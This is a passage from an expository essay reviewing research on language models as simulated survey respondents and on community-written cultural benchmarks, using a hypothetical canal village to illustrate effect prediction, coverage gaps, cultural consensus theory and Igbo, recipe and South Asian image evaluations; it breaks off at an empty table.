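In a survey experiment, researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' answers. To predict the result, they can have a model answer in the role of many different people who have seen each message, then subtract the average answer for one message from the average for the other. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested this with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on 70 experiments that had measured 476 effects in representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants in total. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, and the model predicted the effects at least as well as human forecasters. *Position* (2025), a paper that defends simulation as a research method, calls this the largest test of the method to date.

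*Nature* published a revised version in 2026, with Ashwini Ashokkumar as lead author. The correlation remained high for experiments whose results had not appeared when GPT-4's training data ended, so it did not come only from memorized results. It was lower for a second archive of 15 very large studies. The model also overestimated the size of effects, an error that a correlation does not show. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is a perfect 1. Such a model would help the district office choose among three leaflets about metering, but not decide whether any of them would have enough effect to justify printing it.

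Subtracting one average from another also cancels any errors they share. A model might overestimate support for metering by 20 points both among households that saw a leaflet and among those that did not, and still predict the leaflet's effect exactly. Accurately predicting experimental effects is therefore weak evidence that a model can estimate the level of support. In a comment on the *Nature* study, Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, distinguishes predicting people's responses from understanding people.

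### Differences between the wrong groups

In 2025 Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that models standing in for human participants can both misportray and flatten identity groups. A model misportrays a group when it gives its members views they do not hold. Kumagae and Kaneko report that when Wang and her colleagues tried to reduce flattening by making GPT-4 choose its words more randomly, its written answers were still less diverse than people's.

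The amount of detail in a persona can determine how simulated respondents distort the differences between countries. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that four open models exaggerated these differences when the persona gave only a country and understated them when it gave a detailed profile.

A simulation's answers can also vary as much as real people's do, but with the differences assigned to the wrong people. Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, tested for this with four questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. They divided respondents into more than 600 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. For every pair of groups, they measured how far apart the answers were in the survey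 and in the simulation. They then correlated the two sets of distances. A high correlation meant that groups with similar answers in the survey also tended to have similar answers in the simulation.

The test covered 164 combinations of model version, question and method of getting an answer. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model from OpenAI. The median score for matching the pattern of differences between groups was about 0.06, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. The median score for accuracy, which compares each group's simulated answers with its real ones, was about 0.83. A model can score high on accuracy by giving every group much the same answers, provided that the real groups do not differ greatly. Some groups were probably small enough for chance to affect the differences measured in the survey, so even a second human survey might score well below 1, though it is very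 unlikely to score as low as 0.06.

In the canal example, a simulation with this fault might show roughly the right amount of disagreement about meters, but show it as between old and young when it is actually between households at the head of the canal and those at the tail. An office that relied on the simulation would offer concessions to the wrong people.

### Too much agreement, or too little

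Anthropologists use cultural consensus theory, which Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder published in 1986, to find out what a group agrees on when nobody outside it knows the right answers. It is based on the idea that people who know a shared set of answers will tend to agree with one another. An analyst asks everyone the same questions, calculates how closely each pair of people agree, and then finds the single pattern that accounts for as much of this agreement as possible. Each person gets a competence score for how well their answers fit that pattern, and the group's consensus answer to each question is an average that gives more weight to people with higher scores.

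For example, three villagers with competence scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 say that a water turn should last 4, 4 and 1 hours. The plain average is 3 hours. The average weighted by competence is (0.9 × 4 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.2 × 1) ÷ 2.0, or 3.7 hours, which rounds to 4. "Competence" means only agreement with the shared pattern. The third villager may be a newcomer who does not know the custom, or someone who knows it and thinks it is unjust.

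Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the theory to people's answers to the World Values Survey in ten countries and to answers from ten language models. The models were GPT-4o and nine open models, none newer than 2025. The researchers asked each model, in six wordings, how someone from a given country would answer. They then checked how often the models' consensus answer matched the human one, and whether one shared pattern explained more of the agreement among models than among people. A positive figure for extra agreement in the table means the models agreed with one another more than people did. The more diverse countries were Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States, and the less diverse were Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands.

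| Subject | Matching consensus answers, more diverse countries | Matching consensus answers, less diverse countries | Extra agreement, more diverse countries | Extra agreement, less diverse countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80% | 88% | +0.23 | +0.12 |
| Religious values | 100% | 80% | +0.17 | +0.18 |
| Science and technology | 36% | 48% | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Economic values | 28% | 32% | +0.14 | +0.08 |
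| Well-being | 44% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.31 |

On corruption and religion, the models mostly matched the human consensus but overstated its strength. On science and economics, they agreed with one another, but mostly on answers that differed from the human ones. This is more dangerous because someone who asked several models would take their agreement as confirmation. On well-being, by contrast, people in the less diverse countries agreed with one another much more than the models did. The well-being questions, which concern need more than opinion, asked how often a family had gone without food, medicine, income or shelter, or had felt unsafe at home. The models matched the human consensus on fewer than half of them.

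The prompts named a country but did not describe different people within it, so the 60 sets of answers for each country came from ten models and six wordings, not from 60 simulated citizens. The figures measure how far models agree with one another about a country, so the extra agreement does not show that one model would produce a uniform population if it had varied personas. The low agreement on well-being may also be partly due to the smallest models, which did especially badly there. Pothugunta and Lalor say that their results are not a replacement for asking people.

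### Respondents who resemble nobody

All these tests compare questions or groups. Kumagae and Kaneko compare whole respondents, because a synthetic population can match the real one on every question and still contain combinations of answers that no real person gives. They measure the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers across all questions. If a question has unordered options, two different answers have a difference of 1. If it uses a scale, the difference is the gap between the answers divided by the length of the scale.

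For each real person, they find the nearest simulated respondent. They then take the 95th percentile of these distances, which is large if some real people have nobody like them in the simulation. More questions or fewer respondents would also make it larger, so they divide it by the same figure for the distance from each real person to the nearest other real person. With *H* for the human respondents and *G* for the generated ones, the respondent coverage gap is

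RCG = d₉₅(*H* → *G*) ÷ d₉₅(*H* → *H*)

A value of 1 means that the simulation covers people as well as a second human sample would. The researchers tested the measure on a second human sample and got 1.001 on one survey and 1.000 on the other.

A second ratio, the off-support ratio, uses the distance in the other direction, from each simulated respondent to the nearest real person. It is high when the simulation contains people unlike anyone in the survey. The table shows both ratios for an invented village of four households that answered six yes-or-no questions about water.

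| | Answers of the four households | Households saying yes to each question | Coverage gap | Off-support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real village | YYYYYY, YYYYYN, NNNNNN, NNNNNY | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | | |
| Simulation A | YYYNNN, NNNYYY, YNYNYN, NYNYNY | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Simulation B | YYYYYY, YYYYYN, YYYYYY, YYYYYN | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 2 | 5 | 0 |

Every real household differs from its nearest real neighbour on one question in six, so the denominator is 1/6. Simulation A matches the real total for every question, but the household that said yes to everything and the one that said no to everything each differ from all of A's households on three questions. The numerator is therefore 3/6, and the coverage gap is 3. The real village has two camps, while A puts every household in the middle. Simulation B copies one camp perfectly and leaves out the other, whose households differ from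 B's households on five questions. Its coverage gap is 5 even though all of its households could be real, a pattern Kumagae and Kaneko call contraction.

A September 2026 study tested six language models on American respondents to the World Values Survey and on the 2024 American National Election Studies, a survey about voting and politics, using 100 questions from each. It compared groups of at least 100 people who shared up to eight attributes, and generated 100 simulated respondents for each group.

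Three statistical programs served as comparisons. "Marginals" draws the answer to each question separately, matching the real group's proportions, so whether a simulated person believes in God has no bearing on whether they believe in heaven. "Copula" also reproduces how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are correlated. The latent class program divides the group into two types of people and draws answers separately for each type.

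| | Coverage gap, World Values Survey | Coverage gap, election survey | Off-support ratio, World Values Survey | Off-support ratio, election survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.272 | 1.370 | 0.994 | 1.173 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.218 | 1.353 | 0.840 | 0.838 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 1.347 | 0.992 | 1.213 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.199 | 1.332 | 0.793 | 0.942 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.346 | 1.013 | 1.144 |
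| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.275 | 1.277 | 0.722 | 0.853 |
| Marginals | 1.158 | 1.250 | 0.989 | 1.078 |
| Copula | 1.041 | 1.091 | 0.946 | 0.976 |
| Latent class | 1.105 | 1.143 | 0.959 | 0.950 |

All six models covered real people less well than Marginals, which ignores how answers relate to each other. Gemini, Gemma and Llama showed contraction on both surveys, as in simulation B. The other three models produced simulated respondents unlike anyone in the election survey.

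An older measure of how answers go together did not detect the problem, and Marginals scored 0.994 out of 1 on it for the World Values Survey. The measure compares the average answers of groups, so swapping answers between members of the same group doesn't change the score.

The statistical programs had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same people they used for scoring. To test how much this mattered, they took the groups with at least 200 members and refitted the programs to 100 people whom they left out of the scoring. The coverage gap for Marginals rose by less than 0.01. Every language model still did worse than all three programs, except that Llama and Marginals were practically level on the election survey, at 1.273 and 1.272. The programs still had the advantage of using real answers to the survey's questions. They cannot work without those answers, so an office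 that has surveyed nobody cannot use them in place of a language model. The language models did capture some of how people's opinions fit together. When the researchers adjusted the simulated answers so that each question's proportions matched the real group's, all six models covered people better than Marginals on both surveys, though still less well than Copula and the latent class program. The models had therefore fallen behind Marginals because they got the proportions wrong.

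Most of the six models were small, so Kumagae and Kaneko also tried two stronger ones on a subset of the groups. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 had a coverage gap of 1.262 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of 1.250, just below the 1.266 for Marginals on that subset. On the World Values Survey, their gaps were 1.199 and 1.238, still above the 1.161 for Marginals. Both models showed more contraction than the smaller models from the same companies, staying closer to typical people.

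In the main test, the models received at most three of a simulated person's earlier answers. Giving them all the earlier answers narrowed the gap for every model on both surveys. Gemma then clearly beat Marginals on the World Values Survey, at 1.113, as did Llama on the election survey, at 1.156. No model matched Copula in any setting. Generating more respondents did not close the gap for three open models, even at 10,000 respondents for every 100 people.

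These results depend partly on the choice of the 95th percentile, which focuses on the people a simulation covers worst. At the median, the three models that showed contraction beat Marginals in five of six comparisons, so they represented typical people fairly well and unusual people less well. Both surveys were American, and the researchers did not test personas built from long life stories, which might do better. But an office usually consults a village to find households whose situations it had not thought of, and those are the households a simulation is most likely to leave out.

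### Pilots and averages

Of the uses for simulated respondents, these findings undermine piloting a questionnaire least, mainly because people answer the real survey afterwards, which exposes mistakes. In the Baltimore study by Bafna and colleagues, GPT-4.1 was fairly good at ranking new questions by their average answer but poor at predicting which ones would divide people. A simulated pilot could therefore suggest that most households will like the idea of repairing the sluices, but the office should not drop a question because the simulated respondents all seem to agree.

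Estimating an average is riskier when no survey follows. Models have estimated averages for Americans well, but they can understate or exaggerate the differences between societies, and a village may differ more from the national average than two countries differ from each other. The office cannot know whether its estimate is accurate without asking some of the villagers. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls silicon sampling unreliable and focuses on using models' predictions alongside human answers.

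One way to combine a model's predictions with people's answers is to survey a random sample and use their answers to correct the model's estimate. Suppose a model predicts that the 200 households will want turns of 5 hours on average. The office asks 20 of them, and they want 0.8 hours more on average than the model predicted for those 20, so the corrected estimate is 5.8 hours. Random sampling keeps this estimate from being consistently too high or too low, however bad the model is. But if the model is bad, the estimate is no more precise than one based on the 20 answers alone.

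The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts which households want more than others. If its predictions account for a share *R*² of the variation between people, combining them optimally with *n* human answers is about as informative as having *n* ÷ (1 − *R*²) human answers alone. In the four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, that share was between 1.8% and 10.8%, so 100 human answers combined with predictions would be as informative as about 102 to 112 without them. Predictions based on interviews should add more, but they require someone to conduct the interviews.

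### Consultation and consent

Even if a simulation correctly predicted every household's answer to the metering plan, the office would not have consulted anybody. At a meeting, a farmer can ask who will read the meters, make her agreement conditional on free repairs, or change her mind after hearing from a neighbour. Simulated answers to a questionnaire cover only what the office thought to ask. Better technology might reduce this problem, since a model can also generate objections and conditions.

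A simulation cannot supply people's consent, even if it correctly predicts that they would agree. A surgeon may be certain that a patient would agree to an operation, but if the patient is awake, the surgeon has to ask. Likewise, if a household has a right to its turn at the water, only that household can give it up.

Simulated villagers may also lack the standing to speak for the village. Villagers can choose a delegate, tell her what to say, and replace her if she misrepresents them. They did not choose the model, and the office decides which households to simulate and how to describe them. As Chae and colleagues found with countries, the description can determine whether the same model exaggerates or hides differences. An office could therefore try several versions and keep the one that favoured its plan, perhaps without meaning to. Villagers who objected would then have to argue about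 prompts and sampling, when they might otherwise have voted against the plan.

Defenders of simulation can fairly reply that real consultations are often poor. The people who come to an evening meeting may be the ones with the most land and the fewest children, and simulating an unusual household might produce a point that nobody in the room would have raised. This is a good reason to run a simulation before the meeting and discuss its objections there, but a weaker reason to cancel the meeting, because people who are hard to reach are often unusual in other ways too, and the models covered unusual people worst.

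Consent also matters when researchers build a simulation of a particular person. In the January 2025 Stanford HAI article *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Joon Sung Park says that people should own and control the agents that portray them. A farmer might let an agent based on her interview answer the office's routine questions if she could read and overrule its answers. The agent would then have some authority to answer for her, much as a proxy voter does, and its accuracy would be one of her reasons for keeping it. Her permission would cover only her own household. When the office simulates a typical household at the tail of the canal, no particular person can give or withdraw permission.

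## Tests of cultural knowledge written and judged by community members

Villagers can also check a chatbot directly by writing questions about their own customs and marking its answers. Researchers do something similar with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that they put to many models to compare them.

### What a multiple-choice score measures

Researchers build a cultural benchmark by choosing which parts of a community's life to cover, collecting questions about them and settling the correct answers. Some translate questions written elsewhere, but these mostly test whether a model can follow foreign ideas in a local language. Questions can also follow outside templates even when local people help. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* that BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge in many countries, includes a question about the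 main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving.

Many benchmarks list possible answers, because a program can then do the marking. Suppose each question has four options, and a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest at random. Its expected score is

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4

If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 70% means that it knew 60% of the answers. But a model that can reject two of the three wrong options because they sound odd will get half the questions right without knowing any of the customs, and one that can reject all three will get full marks. The score therefore depends heavily on how plausible the wrong options are. In *Afri-MCQA*, Tonja, Anand and colleagues collected 7,500 questions and answers in 15 African languages, in both text and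 speech. Each question has three plausible wrong answers to prevent this kind of elimination, according to *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa*, an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi.

### Igbo questions with and without options

About 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak Igbo. Uzor and colleagues wrote 296 questions about Igbo food, festivals, kinship, proverbs, etiquette and funerals, drawing on community sources instead of web text. Native speakers reviewed every question, and the team revised or removed any they could not agree on.

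Each question has a multiple-choice version with four options and an open-ended version in which the model explains the answer in two to four sentences, without the options. Each wrong option represents a particular misunderstanding. Some apply Western assumptions, some describe a custom's outward form but not its meaning, some substitute a Yoruba or Hausa custom, and some rely on stereotypes about Africa in general.

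One question concerns the proverb *E kechaa n'obi eke na mkpuke*, which means that people share resources first by extended family and then by nuclear family. The Western option says everyone must get an equal individual portion, whatever their place in the family, "to promote absolute egalitarianism". A model that chose it would have replaced Igbo family order with Western individualism. But a reader who knew nothing about the Igbo might also reject this option, because it sounds more like a political slogan than a proverb.

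The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o mini from 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash from early 2025, and AfriqueQwen 14B, an open model trained for African languages. None was a leading model of 2026. A native-speaking linguist marked the open answers to 59 of the questions without knowing which model had written them. Each answer received a mark from 0 to 2 for accuracy (being correct and specific to Igbo culture), richness (depth and nuance), quality of language, and how well it suited the question. The marks in the table are averages over questions in English and Igbo.

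| Model | Options, in English | Options, in Igbo | Accuracy | Richness | Language | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2% | 98.1% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.99 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 91.1% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.00 | 1.02 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4% | 86.6% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1.94 | 1.01 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 99.5% | 74.4% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 46.1% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.93 | 0.98 |
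| Llama 3 8B Lite | 96.8% | 64.8% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 51.5% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 73.0% | 28.7% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.35 | 0.70 |

GPT-OSS 20B did badly on the multiple-choice questions mainly because it ran out of space while reasoning and left 60.5% of them blank. The other seven models got at least 96% right in English, but most scored close to zero for accuracy when they had to explain. On the 59 questions the linguist marked, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2% of the time and gave a fully correct explanation 26.0% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 87.0% and 2.3%.

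Llama 3.3 70B fell from 99.0% in English to 46.1% in Igbo on the same multiple-choice questions. Since it could choose the right answers in English, the drop mostly measures its ability to process Igbo text rather than its knowledge of Igbo life. On the open-ended questions, six of the eight models scored close to zero in both languages, with no clear difference in accuracy between them.

Gemini 2.0 Flash did better in Igbo. Its average mark for accuracy was 0.24 in English, 0.58 when only the question was in Igbo and 0.78 when the instructions were too. Part of the reason may be that the model could infer from the language which culture the question was about. One of the published questions asks, in English, for the lesson of a proverb about a child who hangs his bag at the height his hand can reach, without mentioning the Igbo. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable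 in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it covers did over 10% better when the prompt named the culture than when they had to infer it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because other questions do name the Igbo.

The benchmark could not test whether models knew how customs differ within Igbo country. The team told the models to answer as people from either Imo or Ebonyi state, and the multiple-choice scores for the two states differed by at most 0.6 points. But each question had the same correct option for both states, so even a model that knew the local differences would have scored the same for both.

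### How strict the marking was

Some of the gap between the two formats may come from the marking. Judging from Gemini 2.0 Flash's averages, the linguist gave 46 of its 177 answers full marks for accuracy, 129 a zero, and only two a 1. Under the guidelines, a 1 is for partly accurate answers, but markers must choose the lower mark when in doubt. An explanation with the right general idea and one wrong detail may therefore have scored the same as one that was entirely made up.

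The linguist gave each answer identical marks for accuracy and richness. Uzor and colleagues reasonably argue that a false explanation cannot be rich, but a short, accurate one should still score higher for accuracy than for richness. The linguist seems to have made one judgement of each answer and recorded it twice. Uzor and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single marker weakens their conclusions, and plan to have two people mark a sample. A second marker seems unlikely to close the gap between 87% and 2%, but might well narrow it.

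A newer model did much better on a different test without answer options. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 short factual questions sourced in 11 languages rather than translated. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, answered 67.9% correctly and 29.6% incorrectly, and declined to answer only 2.6%. A user who did not know the culture would have had trouble telling the wrong answers from the right ones. The result doesn't show how the model would do on the open Igbo questions, because naming a dish is easier than explaining why people serve it at a funeral.

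### Using one model to mark another

Finding native speakers to mark thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model mark them instead. Uzor and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the other seven models' open answers and compared its marks with the linguist's. In the right-hand column, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

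| Criterion | Linguist's average | Gemini's average | Same mark | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.05 | 0.57 | 59.8% | 0.11 |
| Richness | 0.05 | 0.51 | 59.9% | 0.10 |
| Language | 1.49 | 1.58 | 90.9% | 0.83 |
| Suitability | 0.77 | 1.56 | 22.1% | 0.26 |

Gemini could recognise good Igbo but was a poor judge of whether the content was true. It agreed with the linguist on accuracy 59.8% of the time, while a program that always gave zero would have agreed at least 94% of the time, because the linguist gave so many zeros. On suitability, Gemini's scores were on average 0.79 points higher than the linguist's, but it put the answers in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.88. It might therefore be useful for finding which of two models gives more suitable answers, but not for deciding whether either is good enough.

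An obvious explanation for the disagreement is that a model cannot detect fabricated claims about customs it has no information on. Gemini's own explanations had been fully correct only about a quarter of the time. The linguist's strictness may also explain some of the disagreement.

Newer judges also have more trouble with culture than with language. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compares the marks of five models with those of human experts. GPT-5.4's marks differed from the experts' by an average of 12.2 percentage points on cultural tasks and 8.2 on linguistic ones. Grok 4.3's differed by 15.4 and 10.6, and the other three models, including Claude Opus 4.7, showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. The models marked from lists of specific things a good answer should contain or avoid, which may have helped them. Arabic also has far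 more written material than Igbo, so automated marking may not work as well for a community with little in writing.

### What benchmark designers leave out

Anthropologists have broader objections to these tests. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 well-known benchmarks, though its table lists 21, and found six recurring faults.

| Design choice | Benchmarks with the fault, of 21 | What goes wrong |
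|---|---|---|
| Taking material from online platforms | 20 | Urban, Western and well-connected people count for more |
| Letting a few annotators speak for a group | 16 | Differences of class, age, sex and religion disappear |
| Reducing moral judgement to survey scales | 7 | People cannot say that it depends |
| Treating a country as a culture | 6 | Minorities and people abroad disappear |
| Assuming that members agree | 6 | The majority's answer becomes the correct one |
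| Removing the context | 4 | Nobody knows who is asking whom, or why |

The benchmark SeaExam gives Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand a single label. Social Chemistry 101 collects people's varied reasons for their judgements but trains models on the most common answers. AlKhamissi and colleagues also sort benchmarks by whether they treat culture as facts to know, preferences to match, behaviour that people adapt to the occasion, or stereotypes to avoid. They find that most of the prominent ones cover only facts and preferences.

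The counts are only a rough guide. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the benchmarks by hand and do not claim that the selection is representative. Their judgements are also inconsistent in places. They criticise BBQ, a test of stereotypes, for presenting questions without social history, but their table does not mark it as lacking context. They did not test whether fixing a benchmark's faults would change the models' scores or ranking.

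By these standards the Igbo benchmark is better than most, since its questions come from community sources and concern a people rather than a country. But its writers removed the questions on which members disagreed, so it still relies on the assumption that members agree. They had little choice, because a multiple-choice question needs one correct answer. However, people seldom need advice about a custom that everybody understands the same way. For the canal, this method would keep a question about who opens the main gate in spring and drop the one about a turn missed because of mourning.

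Researchers can instead ask people open questions about what matters to them, but they still have to sort the answers. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) used a survey that had asked people in nine countries which artifacts, practices and other attributes of their culture they considered most important. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the answers into 11 subjects, such as cuisine, sports and religious rituals. The researchers counted how often Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku mentioned each subject when describing the same countries. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched people's priorities less well in countries culturally further from the United States, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no clear trend. The three models also made almost the same errors, with correlations above 0.97.

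The sorting makes these results hard to interpret. Architecture and physical spaces accounted for an average of 45% of what people mentioned, which seems implausibly high. One Japanese respondent listed shrines, temples, visits to family graves and two Buddhist observances. The program filed this answer under architecture, events, customs and values, but not under religious rituals. If it overcounted architecture in people's answers, all three models would appear to underrepresent architecture, and that alone would make their errors look alike.

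### Recommending recipes to people from elsewhere

Saha and colleagues used their story of the octopus to argue for testing how a model handles an unfamiliar culture. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, tests models in this way.

For each of nine subjects, including food, currency, religion and house numbers, the researchers asked eight models the same question about 170 countries. They used the probability that a model gave to every possible answer to calculate which countries it treated as similar. One measure, effective rank, estimates the number of distinct patterns. Another, the spectral gap ratio, rises as countries become more alike. Currencies have many patterns and little overlap. National foods also have many patterns, but they should form clusters because neighbouring countries share ingredients and ways of cooking.

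*Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), MBZUAI's article about the research, reports that all eight models got food wrong, treating a country's cuisine as though it were as distinctive as its currency. The researchers infer that models learn national dishes as separate labels. They compared the models with the expectations of 80 people from 16 world regions, who ranked the nine subjects by how much they thought answers would vary between countries.

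In a second experiment, six models recommended recipes to users played by GPT-4o. Ten volunteers had described their breakfast habits, and each simulated user had the habits of one volunteer. An automated judge scored 1,200 conversations on how well the final recipe suited the user and how hard the model had tried to understand the user first. Llama models, which had done well on the test of cultural structure, asked better questions and gave more suitable recipes. Gemma models had done well on older tests of facts but lagged in this experiment. Aya-8B improved only when the researchers prompted it to ask about the user's background.

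Seven of the volunteers then rated a sample of conversations without knowing which model had produced them. They ranked the models much as the automated judge had, but found even the better models' recipes repetitive, shallow and full of clichés.

The researchers conclude that their measure of structure predicts how well a model will help someone from an unfamiliar culture. The evidence is weak because they tested only six models, and the Llama and Gemma models differ in many other ways. The largest model had 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and none was a big commercial system. The result for Aya-8B may be more useful in practice. Saha and colleagues had suggested that the whole system, not just the model inside it, should handle clarifying and negotiating, and a developer can add an instruction to ask questions first without retraining the model.

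### People judging pictures of their own culture

In all these tests, researchers decided in advance what counted as a good answer. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, let people from the cultures in question decide instead. The term "thick evaluations" comes from the idea of thick description. Local partners helped recruit 15 participants from India, 11 from Pakistan and 11 from Sri Lanka, with different social backgrounds.

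Each participant wrote requests for pictures based on their own experience, such as Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore. The researchers generated the pictures and asked each participant to comment on whether they were good representations, without defining "good" or "representation". The participants then discussed the pictures and made more in workshops that lasted about four hours.

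Standard tests of such pictures measure how closely they resemble reference photographs, count skin tones and apparent genders, or collect ratings from anonymous online workers. Qadri and colleagues found that participants used five criteria, and only one of them, correctness, closely resembled the criteria in standard tests. Correctness includes, for example, whether a picture of the Lotus Tower in Sri Lanka shows the right shape.

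Participants also noticed what was missing. One Sri Lankan said that the pictures never showed a beach, although the country is an island. They considered whether details were specific enough, such as whether a sari was Marathi or a more general North Indian style. They also checked whether everything in a scene belonged together, and objected to people boating at a Sikh temple and to women in jewellery at a press club where women go to protest. Finally, they considered what the pictures implied. A Pakistani participant complained that all the men had beards, which repeated a foreign stereotype even though each man might have been realistic on his own.

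A chatbot's advice can fail in the same ways. It might describe the canal rotation correctly but suggest that the farmer bring up the missed turn at the funeral. Her neighbours would notice this mistake at once, but a test of facts would not detect it.

The participants often disagreed. Some Pakistanis wanted fewer women in traditional clothes because they thought such pictures made the country look backward, while another participant thought the pictures should not be based on a small minority who dressed differently. One man said officials would want a spotless Pakistan, but he wanted the stray cats and electricity poles. Some participants disagreed because they did not know about one another's lives. When the Pakistani group discussed the festival of Nauroz, one person described contests with eggs, another described music and sports, and a third had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi.

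Even a perceptive member is therefore an expert on only part of a country. Discussion helped people fill such gaps and sometimes changed what they thought a picture should show, which could not have happened to a marker working alone. But the method takes hours of people's time, and because it produces no score, it cannot easily show whether a new model is better than the last one. Qadri and colleagues want it to supplement standard tests, not replace them. They studied only pictures, and say researchers still have to work out how to adapt the method to text.

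### Explaining a custom and understanding it

Uzor and colleagues infer from the poor explanations that the models have not learned Igbo culture in any language. The same reasoning would lead to wrong conclusions about people. Some of the South Asian participants knew that a picture was wrong but could say only that "there's a vibe". A woman who has greeted her elders correctly all her life may be unable to say why the greeting takes the form it does, but she still understands it.

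The inference is more reasonable for a chatbot that gives advice, because it has only its words to show understanding, while the woman shows hers through what she does. People who can't explain a custom also tend to admit it, or say that things have always been done that way, which misleads nobody. The models usually invented a reason. When the questions were in English, the linguist's main verdict on 93% of the open answers was that they were made up, which is a good reason not to trust those models' explanations of Igbo customs.

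A model's wrong explanation of a custom is limited evidence that it would give bad advice about what to do. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models could define a concept correctly and then misapply it, and the reverse may also be possible. For example, a model might correctly tell a visitor to let the host break the kola nut but give a false reason. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to test models on particular cases, including new ones, and compare their decisions with those of people who live by the custom.

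They would also need to know how well members do at the same task. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy score of 0.53 out of 2 on the 59 open questions would look very poor if Igbo adults averaged 1.9, but quite good if they averaged 0.8 because many had never thought about what a kola nut with five lobes means. The members should write under the same limits as the models, and several people of different ages and from different places should mark all the answers without knowing who or what wrote them. For the multiple-choice questions, it would help to know how well people who know nothing about the Igbo could do by elimination.

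Cultural consensus theory, which Pothugunta and Lalor used to compare models with national surveys, could put members and models on one scale by giving each a competence score based on the members' answers. The scores make sense only if the members share one pattern of answers. To check this, analysts divide the strength of the main pattern of agreement by that of the next strongest. They treat a ratio above 3 as a sign of a single shared culture, as *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) explains.

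Suppose two villagers live at the head of the canal and two at the tail. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, villagers at the same end agree at a level of 0.8 and villagers at opposite ends at 0.7. The main pattern of agreement then has a strength of 1 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 3.2, and the next strongest, which contrasts the two ends, has a strength of 1 + 0.8 − 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.4. The ratio is 8, so the village has one set of answers. If agreement between the ends is only 0.2, the strengths are 2.2 and 1.4 and the ratio is about 1.6. A single competence score would then mean little, and in a village with one larger camp it would favour a model whose answers matched the majority's. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, developed a method for finding several groups with different shared beliefs, so that researchers could score a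 model against each one.

A high ratio doesn't rule out disputes. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment* applied the check to panels of four simulated people per country, who judged 310 moral scenarios. The typical ratio was above 20 for the two models with published figures, but the four still split on about one scenario in ten on average. A village might similarly agree on almost everything but disagree about how to handle a missed turn.

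None of the studies of Igbo customs, recipes or South Asian pictures included such a comparison. Uzor and colleagues did not ask Igbo speakers to answer the open questions, and the recipe study did not compare the models with a human cook. Some multiple-choice benchmarks do report human scores, but when community members have written the answers and removed disputed questions, other members should score well almost automatically.

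The sociologist Harry Collins's 2015 test comes closer to a fair comparison, although it involved physicists and no language model. Specialists in the field answered the same questions as Collins, so his marks could be compared with theirs.

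## Whether local data and local languages close the gap

A chatbot might give a Bengali speaker an American answer for any of three reasons. The Bengali answer may never have been in the training data. The model may have learned it but use it only when the question contains the right cue. Or post-training may have suppressed an answer that the original text predictor would have given. Each of these would produce a different experimental result.

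| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
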